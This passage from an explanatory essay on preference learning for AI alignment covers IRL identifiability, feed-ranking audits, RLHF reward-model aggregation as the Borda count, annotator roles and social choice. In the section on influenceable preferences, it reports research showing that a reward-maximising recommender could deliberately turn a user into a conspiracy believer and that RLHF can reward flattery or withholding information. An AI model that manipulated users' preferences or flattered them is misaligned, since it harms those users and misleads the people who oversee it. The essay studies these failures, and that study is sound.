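| Perfectly perverse | Not to do what she does | Always picks what she wants least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Would act the same whatever she wanted |
| Reversed | The opposite of the ordinary list | The ordinary way, but aiming at what she doesn't want |

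Any program that contains Ana's wants and her way of choosing can also generate her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanations in which she is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or indifferent add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as short as possible.

The ordinary explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to include the finding from one experiment that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the ordinary explanation is longer, but their point about the reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing an explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so we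 can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the correct explanation would be the shortest. But to design such a language, one would already have to know which explanation was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length didn't solve the problem either.

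Looking inside people's heads might reveal their preferences better than watching their behaviour. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But we would first have to know which brain activity represents winning.

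Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people infer one another's wants fairly well, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

These assumptions needn't be moral. Ana and Ben could both accept that people don't systematically defeat their own aims, which is enough to exclude the perverse and reversed explanations. But the system can't determine from this whether an addict's craving is one of the person's wants or a fault in their planner. That depends partly on a view of what is good for the person.

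A later result suggests that the difficulty doesn't depend on outlandish explanations. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents that discount the future hyperbolically or in some other non-exponential way. They found that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its preferences to identify the best policy for it.

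### Building in a weakness for doughnuts

Researchers can also build into the system, in advance, the sorts of mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the Boltzmann model. Their system compares many possible people who differ in tastes, beliefs, impatience and reliability, and calculates which of them would most probably have behaved as the real person did.

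In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her as she eats it and −8 a moment later, while a meal at the café is worth 3 and then 5. The café is better overall, with a total of 8 against 2. Suppose also that she divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the café 3/6 + 5/7, or about 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, now two steps away, 3/3 + 5/4 = 2.25, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

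Evans and colleagues then gave the system three walks by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. A system that did not allow for inconsistency would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the third walk as noise. Theirs gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. This figure rose when the researchers assumed in advance that very erratic behaviour was less likely, so it partly reflects their assumptions.

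They checked the result by showing the same walks to 50 people, and 54% of them also said that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is close to an even split. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs explained a single walk in their own words. They mentioned temptation less often than simpler explanations, such as the walker not knowing about a closer doughnut shop.

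The 59% also depends on a decision about what to call a preference. Evans and colleagues use the undiscounted total, so the attraction of the doughnut at the door counts as a temptation. Someone could fit the same equations to the same walks, call the discounted value at the door the preference, and conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts whenever she is next to some. This is the choice between Ana's long-run self and the Ana who has to do the running, and the modeller makes it before collecting any data. Using human judges as the standard doesn't avoid the choice, because the judges have views about temptation too. Evans and colleagues say finding an alternative to that standard is a priority.

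### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have been learning preferences from behaviour on a large scale for years. Their ranking systems mostly predict what each user will click, share, reply to or linger over. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these systems give people what they say they want.

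In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users liked Twitter's selection very slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. These were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and across all topics Twitter's selection contained more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so someone who judged only by behaviour might conclude that users preferred it, including its political tweets.

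One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. People's considered answers can be as one-sided as their clicks, and a platform that wants its users to hear from opponents has to base that aim on something other than either.

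A newer audit shows that clicks can also indicate conflicting preferences. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own, so the ranking tended to favour values they cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

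Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies contribute to the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to things that didn't, presumably to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers recorded fewer than a thousand likes, reposts and replies, and haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch. Still, a company that learns from behaviour has to decide how far to treat an angry reply as evidence of what someone wants, and it can't settle that from the record of replies.

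### From instructions to values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose Ana, who is trying to save money, asks an assistant for the most exciting night out possible. If it follows her instructions literally, it may book her a night-time parachute jump. If it follows her intentions, it will choose something local and reasonably safe, which is what she means. If it follows the preferences her behaviour reveals, it will send her to a casino, because she usually goes to one.

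An assistant that followed Ana's informed preferences would do what she would choose if she were rational and had thought about the odds. One that followed her interests would do what was best for her, which might mean dinner with friends. One that followed values would do what Ana or her society thinks it morally ought to do, and might refuse to deal with a casino that preyed on addicts.

Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences alone because people choose things that harm them, want to control other people's private lives, and learn to expect too little. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but to find them designers have to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they observe, and he says the method is then "no longer strictly empiricist".

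One could argue that filtering data about preferences is still learning from data, just as an astronomer who discards readings from a faulty telescope is still doing astronomy. But the astronomer can test the telescope on a star whose position is already known, and there is usually no such independent check on what Ana really wants. The comparison works best for cases like Fred's, where everyone can see which box holds the diamond, and worst for cravings and moods, where people disagree about whether behaviour misrepresents what the person wants.

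Gabriel also points out that designers who want a system to learn morality from human conduct must still decide whose conduct to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. He favours values, or principles that combine several of the targets, which leaves open who should choose the principles.

### Answers that change within a fortnight

This section has so far assumed that the person being observed has stable wants, even if they are hard to infer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable people's moral judgements are when researchers collect them to train an AI system. Participants imagined that one kidney was available for two patients and chose who should get it. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and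 whether they had committed violent crimes.

Each session had 60 such choices, and participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. Keswani and colleagues analysed data from the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

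When participants saw the same case more than once, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient than when there were more considerations on both sides. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, since people who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

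The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Each person's models were less similar when the sessions were further apart, though the trend was weak. This suggests that some people were changing how they decided, as well as wavering over particular cases.

Both kinds of instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were unstable in both ways with the 147 who were stable in both. When they trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. When they trained one small language model on everybody's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse for everyone. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

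Better models could reduce these errors but not remove them. If someone picks patient A eight times out of ten and nothing about the case explains the other two choices, the best possible predictor will be wrong a fifth of the time. A system that always chose A might be more consistent than the person, but it would have to treat the other two choices as mistakes.

Whether the changes in participants' answers were mistakes depends on why they happened. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. If they were tired and taking shortcuts, their early answers are the better guide, but if they were working out what they thought, the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons. That would help, though someone would still have to judge which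 reasons made a change legitimate.

The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and doctors judging real patients might be more consistent. But two weeks is a short time, and people have much longer than that to change their minds about a casino.

### When the system changes the preference

A system that people use every day can also change what they want. A company might show someone a manipulative advertisement, see the person buy the product, and conclude that it had learned what they liked. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the purchase has at least two explanations. The person may now want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

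*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. The usual model assigns a fixed reward to each action in a given situation. Here, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Each video is scored by Bob's preferences when he sees it, so the first scores −100 and each later one scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him three videos scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system that maximises the total score will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

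Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob but not everyone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people at first but later makes them distrust the site. A short-sighted system will show it, while one that plans further ahead will learn to avoid it.

They compare eight goals that designers could give such a system:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main difficulty |
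|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores any objections they had before it changed them |
| Their preferences at the start | Holds them to views they might have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Rules out helping them improve on those, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
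| Their preferences at each moment, with a ban on changing them | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Their preferences now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One favoured set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set they could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |

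Carroll and colleagues think the second goal resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot learns to score well on a reward model, a function that developers fit to people's comparisons of answers. People judge an answer after it has influenced them, so the training can reward flattery or hiding information.

The third goal can keep people from revising their preferences, although it looks safer. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It will keep encouraging those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it later may not help, because by then its encouragement may have stopped him from questioning them.

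The last and most cautious goal lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would accept the result. Bob's original self objects to the videos, so the system leaves him alone. But the rule also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce, and the more selves there are, the less they will agree on. It also assumes that doing nothing is an option, whereas a social media feed has to show posts in some order.

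Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight goals either permits influence people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story that calls for a different answer. If the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that Bob dreads but would come to love, the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would want the system to push him a little. The rewards don't include whatever makes one change worse than the other, whether that is something about conspiracy theories and pianos or about how each change happens.

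They remain cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so. This is a fair point, but a friend who does it well judges which changes are good for us, and we can argue with our friends.

### Governing how preferences change

Some researchers now want designers to consider how preferences develop, instead of looking for one set of preferences to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose conditions keep changing. The people gradually adjust their values to the new conditions. Each assistant's model of its user's values is always slightly out of date, and its influence pulls the user back towards those older values.

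For one person and one assistant, if conditions change at a steady speed v, the user's values end up behind them by

v(α + λ) / (λw)

where w is how quickly the user learns from experience, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, and α is how strongly it pulls. With no pull, the lag is v/w. In the standard settings of the simulation, α and λ are both 0.1, which doubles the lag. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger "value lock-in", and suggest that assistants should adapt as their users and societies change.

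These results come from equations, not from observing people. The model also counts falling behind as a loss, which is reasonable if society is adjusting to a new technology but not if it is becoming crueller. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. Parfit's young nobleman, who made his wife promise to hold him to his socialism, would have wanted an assistant with a very strong pull.

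In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should set conditions on how the systems do this. Changes in people's preferences should be coherent and well grounded in evidence, and people should endorse them on reflection. The process should also leave people more capable and not manipulate them.

The case of the man whose government tricked him into adopting a child shows that endorsement on reflection isn't enough by itself. The condition against manipulation excludes what the government did, and Ana and Ben could both accept that condition today without first agreeing about gambling. But suppose Ana's assistant reminds her of her losses every time she mentions the casino, and after a year she stops wanting to go. Ben and Ana's friends may disagree about whether the assistant kept her informed or wore her down.

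## What happens when an AI system is trained on the pooled preferences of people who disagree?

Ana's assistant learned only from Ana, but developers who use RLHF usually fit a single reward model to the choices of many hired annotators, who often disagree.

### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the most common way of fitting the reward model, which uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score for reply A, the formula is:

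probability of preferring A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β set to 1. Fitting adjusts the scores until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. If A and B are the only replies and 60% of people picked A, A's score ends up ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's.

The developer then trains the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern and colleagues show that in ideal conditions this training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(b × its score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the larger b is. Suppose the chatbot used to give A and B equally often. If b is 10, the odds of A become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot now gives A 98% of the time, although 40% of the annotators preferred B.

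If the 40% really do hold a different opinion, the score is a compromise between the two groups, and it isn't obvious what kind.

### The score follows an old voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on the pooled preferences of people who disagree ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. It covers disagreement that comes from "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what standard they have in mind.

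The Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B with strength 1, and the other 40 prefer B with strength 5. Adding up the strengths puts B ahead by 200 to 60, but A wins the comparisons 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though some students badly need them.

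This arithmetic assumes that annotators always pick the reply they prefer. If they chose by the Bradley–Terry formula instead, people with mild preferences would often pick the other reply, so A would get only about 44% of the choices and B would win. But this doesn't reliably correct the problem, because if every preference were three times as strong, A would get 57% and win again, while the sum would still favour B.

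A better algorithm can't fix this without more information. If annotators always pick what they prefer, a 60–40 split looks the same whether the minority cares five times as much or everyone cares equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. They also point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. Gil's craving for heroin is an example of an extreme preference that would be dangerous to cater to.

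The Borda count can also make the result depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each reply gets two points for a first place and one for a second:

| Reply | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that only about 42% do. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. Everyone prefers B to C, so including C raises B's score by adding comparisons that B always wins.

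C might be a clumsy paraphrase of B. Developers often sample candidate replies from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same answer. The outcome can therefore depend on how many versions of each answer the model produced, even if nobody's preferences change.

Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. Small changes in the method can also affect the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which counts how many other replies each reply beats by a majority. A wins under that rule because it beats both B and C.

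### What better rules can offer

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to reduce the effect of paraphrases by giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but somebody still has to decide how to measure resemblance.

More surprisingly, a reward model can rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator. This wouldn't happen if each reply's score could be set independently, but real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every reply, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting can cause this failure in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of features, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may get that one wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026)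 offers a fitting method that less often contradicts a unanimous preference, and less often breaks a similar condition about majorities.

A more detailed reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) found that a model that distinguishes more replies loses less information but may also reveal more majority cycles like the one over the casino, the park and the housing. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since scores always put the options in order. In their experiments on real and artificial data, a model of intermediate detail often fit best.

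Another approach, Nash learning, does not use scores. It trains the chatbot so that people prefer its replies to any rival's at least half the time on average. In the example with the paraphrase, the chatbot would always give A. If the majorities for the casino, park and housing formed a cycle with equal margins, it would recommend each a third of the time.

Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning also has a better guarantee for average utility than standard training. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and η measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. When η is large, standard training can achieve as little as about 1/η of the best possible average, while Nash learning achieves at least about 2/η. No method that gets one anonymous comparison from each annotator can guarantee more. The guarantees get weaker as annotators become more reliable because their choices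 then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

Developers could also collect more information. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out what mix of opinions the population holds. Response times may give some idea of how strongly people feel. With richer data, they could aim for something other than the highest total utility. For example, one reply might have a utility of 2 for everybody, while another has a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The totals are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the first reply.

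*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. It doesn't determine how much weight each person gets or how much harm is too much, so someone has to decide both. Making those decisions explicitly seems better than leaving them implicit in a fitting procedure.

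All of these rules also take the pool of annotators as given. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. They varied which groups' ratings they used and technical choices such as how to handle disagreement, and both affected how the models behaved.

### When no answer is acceptable to everyone

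Perhaps no rule could satisfy people with opposing moral views. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that "universal moral alignment" is impossible in principle, however much data developers collect. In their model, each group judges every action in every situation either acceptable or unacceptable. A system is universally aligned if it never does anything that any group finds unacceptable.

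According to one argument, no single policy can be aligned with every group if three assumptions hold. The first is that each group's judgements are consistent. The second is that some groups disagree, meaning that in at least one situation one group accepts an action that another rejects. The third is that the system has to do something substantive, so it can't satisfy everyone by refusing to answer.

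The second assumption, as formally stated, is too weak to support this conclusion. Suppose one group accepts a dinner of pork or vegetables and another accepts only vegetables. They disagree about pork, but a cook who always serves vegetables satisfies both. The argument must assume a situation in which no available action is acceptable to everyone. The conclusion then follows immediately, and the interesting question is how often such situations arise.

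Habib and colleagues also argue that a compromise can fail everybody. Suppose each of N groups gives a different action an approval of 1 and every other action a low approval of ε. If the system picks among the N actions at random, each group's average approval is 1/N + (1 − 1/N)ε. With four groups and an ε of 0.1, that is 0.325. If every group requires an average of at least 0.4, the system satisfies none of them, whereas always choosing one group's favourite would satisfy that group. This is a good objection to random compromise, but a developer doesn't have to compromise at random.

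The argument doesn't show that all the groups' views are equally good or that every policy is equally unfair. A group might also think an action is wrong and still accept that the system may take it, as the casino's opponent might accept losing a fair count. The argument also doesn't rule out giving different people different answers. That could work if Ana and Ben each want advice about their own evenings, but not if they are asking whether the town should license a casino, because the town can't both license it and refuse. If a chatbot explains both sides of the dispute, it is unclear whether it has avoided the question or given an answer that both groups can accept.

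### What annotators' choices measure

Habib and colleagues blame part of the problem on comparisons, which make people choose one answer even when they would accept both or neither. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They used a language model to help write prompts on topics from Malaysian forums and social media, then had three models answer each prompt. Three people judged the answers to each prompt, drawn from a group of twenty Malaysians from a range of ethnic groups. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, gave a reason, and could accept as many answers as they liked.

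The final data covered 107 prompts and 963 ratings. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three answers. Individual judges accepted more than one answer to a prompt 70% of the time. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others, including some that most judges accepted. For a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business custom.

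The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds. People accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study therefore shows that people are often happy with several answers, but not that they agree about which ones. Being happy with several answers is enough to make forced choices misleading, because someone who likes both answers and slightly prefers A produces the same record as someone who picks A because they think B is disgraceful. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that forced choices hide whether a person was torn over something important or thought the difference was trivial.

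Some recorded choices may hardly reflect a preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and ten participants repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but 59% if they had called it slightly better.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar instability in two existing datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. One annotator had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a dataset about harmful requests, they compared the ratings that the same person gave to requests that were worded differently but meant the same thing. About 17% of these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

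Ghafouri and colleagues then tried removing the least consistent annotators from the second dataset. This reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent people also makes the verdicts stricter. Removing them might be right if they were careless, but some may have found the cases difficult. The researchers don't claim to know whether it leads to better reward models.

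### Wants or judgements?

Consistency checks can't show what question a person is answering. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Both could be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might provide evidence about some fact or about what the wider community thinks. Or they might have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

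Developers have given annotators different roles without always saying so. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, to the researchers' own preferences. They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne thinks vague instructions often leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views, so different annotators may apply different standards.

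The annotators' role matters because the same votes can call for different responses from the developer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for a casino, and 60 of 100 annotators think it should comply while 40 think it should refuse. If they are applying company policy, the developer can look up the policy and overrule whichever side misread it. If they are saying what they personally want, the developer needs to know how strongly the 40 object. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the 60–40 split is an estimate of that, provided the annotators are typical of the community.

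But suppose they are judging a matter of fact, such as whether the advertisement breaks the law. If each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and both answers were equally likely before the vote, the odds that the 60 are right are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or about 3,300 to 1. The developer could then justifiably ignore the other 40. If the 40 were expressing wants, the same reasoning would mean treating the wants of two-fifths of the population as measurement error.

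A better aggregation rule can't find out which of these is going on, because its input is the same 60 votes and 40 votes each time. The most it can do is detect that something is dividing people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer:

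| Reward model | Scored the dangerous reply above the safe one |
|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness choices | 52% |
| Trained on harmlessness choices | 4% |
| Trained on both, one score per reply | 25% |
| Trained on both, a range of scores per reply, judged by the low end | 13% |

The last method estimates how much opinions about each reply vary. It detected more conflict in the combined data than in either part alone, without information about which question each annotator had answered. But it would detect the same conflict if everyone had answered one question and had different tastes. Judging replies by the low end of the estimated range is also a decision to give objections extra weight. That makes sense for replies that give dangerous instructions, but it could let a few offended people block a harmless joke.

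Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding what role annotators should have in each. A developer could ask lawyers whether the casino advertisement is legal and ask a representative group of residents whether they object to it. Ben might say that the advertisement is legal, that he objects to it, and that he wouldn't mind if the chatbot wrote it anyway. The developer would understand his views much better, but would still have to decide which of his three answers to train on.

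## Can a fair procedure replace a prior account of which preferences count?

A developer who can't decide which of Ben's three answers to train on might let the public decide. A fair procedure would then make the choice, so nobody would need a theory of which preferences count. The town could likewise vote first on whether to count excited or calm preferences, then apply the result to the casino.

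### What someone has to decide first

Seth Baum says designers can't leave three decisions to an AI system: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find those views out) and aggregation (how to combine them). These decisions also come before any such vote. Standing and measurement together amount to a selection rule.

His main example is a driverless car. Driving fast suits the passengers, but almost everyone else would benefit if the car saved energy. One study found that such cars' energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on their programming. If the car learns from its passengers' choices, the preferences of people outside it don't count.

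How preferences are measured matters even when a car has only one passenger. Suppose she is an environmentalist who drives fast. The car will speed if it copies her driving, but not if it follows her answers about how she ought to drive. Both methods are easy to build, and there is some reason to think either one captures her true view. If the designers pick the method whose results they prefer, they are choosing between speed and the environment themselves.

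Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can go wrong with aggregation. It learned from anyone who talked to it on Twitter, so people who sent more messages had more influence, and a persistent minority taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this. But if AI systems ever had votes too, anyone could outvote humanity by making enough copies of one.

Baum considers why designers might still want to follow society's views. Some would rather not think about ethics, but he says they have to do so to set the process up. Others believe that crowds are wiser than individuals, but calling the crowd's answer better requires a standard that didn't come from the crowd. A third reason, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, holds only in a weaker form. Consulting people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, but can't eliminate it.

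### Voting on the rules of the vote

Perhaps the town could also vote on who gets a say. Suppose it has 100 adults and 50 teenagers, and the teenagers want to vote on the casino. If only the adults decide whether to admit them, and 60 are against, the teenagers lose 60 to 40. If the teenagers take part and all vote to be admitted, they win 90 to 60. Each electorate approves its own membership, so majority support can't show which one is right. Voting on who should take part in that vote would raise the same question.

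Measurement has a similar problem. If the residents vote on whether excited or calm preferences should count, they have to vote in one mood or another. If they vote on whether to correct people's mistakes, Cai will vote while still believing in the burglaries.

Real towns end this regress by following a law or custom that determines who can vote. This is sensible in practice, but a long-standing electorate may still exclude people who should be included.

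### Where the moral judgement goes

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that developers who combine people's views have only moved the moral judgement, often to a place where it is harder to see. They describe a social media company deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in a war. Removing it would respect norms about protecting children, but leaving it up would preserve a historical document and keep public-domain material available.

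Suppose the company counts the considerations in favour of each option. Leaving the picture up gets two and removing it gets one. If an option needs at least two to be acceptable, only leaving it up qualifies. If a single serious objection rules an option out, neither qualifies. Letting users vote would spare the company from choosing between these rules, but each user would then have to weigh dignity against history, in private and perhaps carelessly, and the company would still have to decide which users to ask.

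The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2024) make the opposing case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Developers have to combine conflicting feedback somehow. Social choice theorists have spent decades studying the faults of different methods, so developers would do better to use their results than to improvise. For example, some voting rules are independent of clones, which means that adding paraphrases of an answer can't sway the result as it can under the Borda count.

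This is a strong case for choosing an aggregation rule carefully, and Baum and Slavkovik accept much of it. They call independence of clones and strategy-proofness (nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences) relatively uncontroversial. They have more doubts about anonymity, the requirement that it shouldn't matter who holds which view. A group choosing lunch may reasonably give extra weight to the person whose birthday it is. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong should be able to block it on their own phone, however everyone else would vote.

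A defender of social choice could build such exceptions into the rule, as Sen did when he gave Prude and Lewd authority over their own reading. But somebody would first have to decide which matters are personal. Ana thinks an evening at the casino is her own business, while Ben thinks the town's character is everyone's business, so somebody would have to settle their dispute before applying a rule that gives individuals authority over personal matters.

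### Compromise, evidence or principle?

Voting isn't the only way to respond to moral disagreement. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) begins with two easier kinds of disagreement. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, so they need a compromise. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, so they need evidence. It is much less obvious what would help Emma and Fred, who disagree about whether they are obliged to give their holiday money to charity.

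Robinson distinguishes three responses to moral disagreement. A moral solution applies some principle to the case and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution, such as a vote, uses people's views to find an outcome that is fair to them. An epistemic solution treats those views as evidence of what is morally true.

A majority vote and an expected-value calculation can give different results from the same information. Suppose an AI system concludes from the town's disagreement that Ben has an even chance of being right about gambling. It scores opening the casino at −10 if he is right and +4 if he is wrong. The expected value is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 4 = −3, so the system keeps the casino shut. A majority of the town could still vote to open it.

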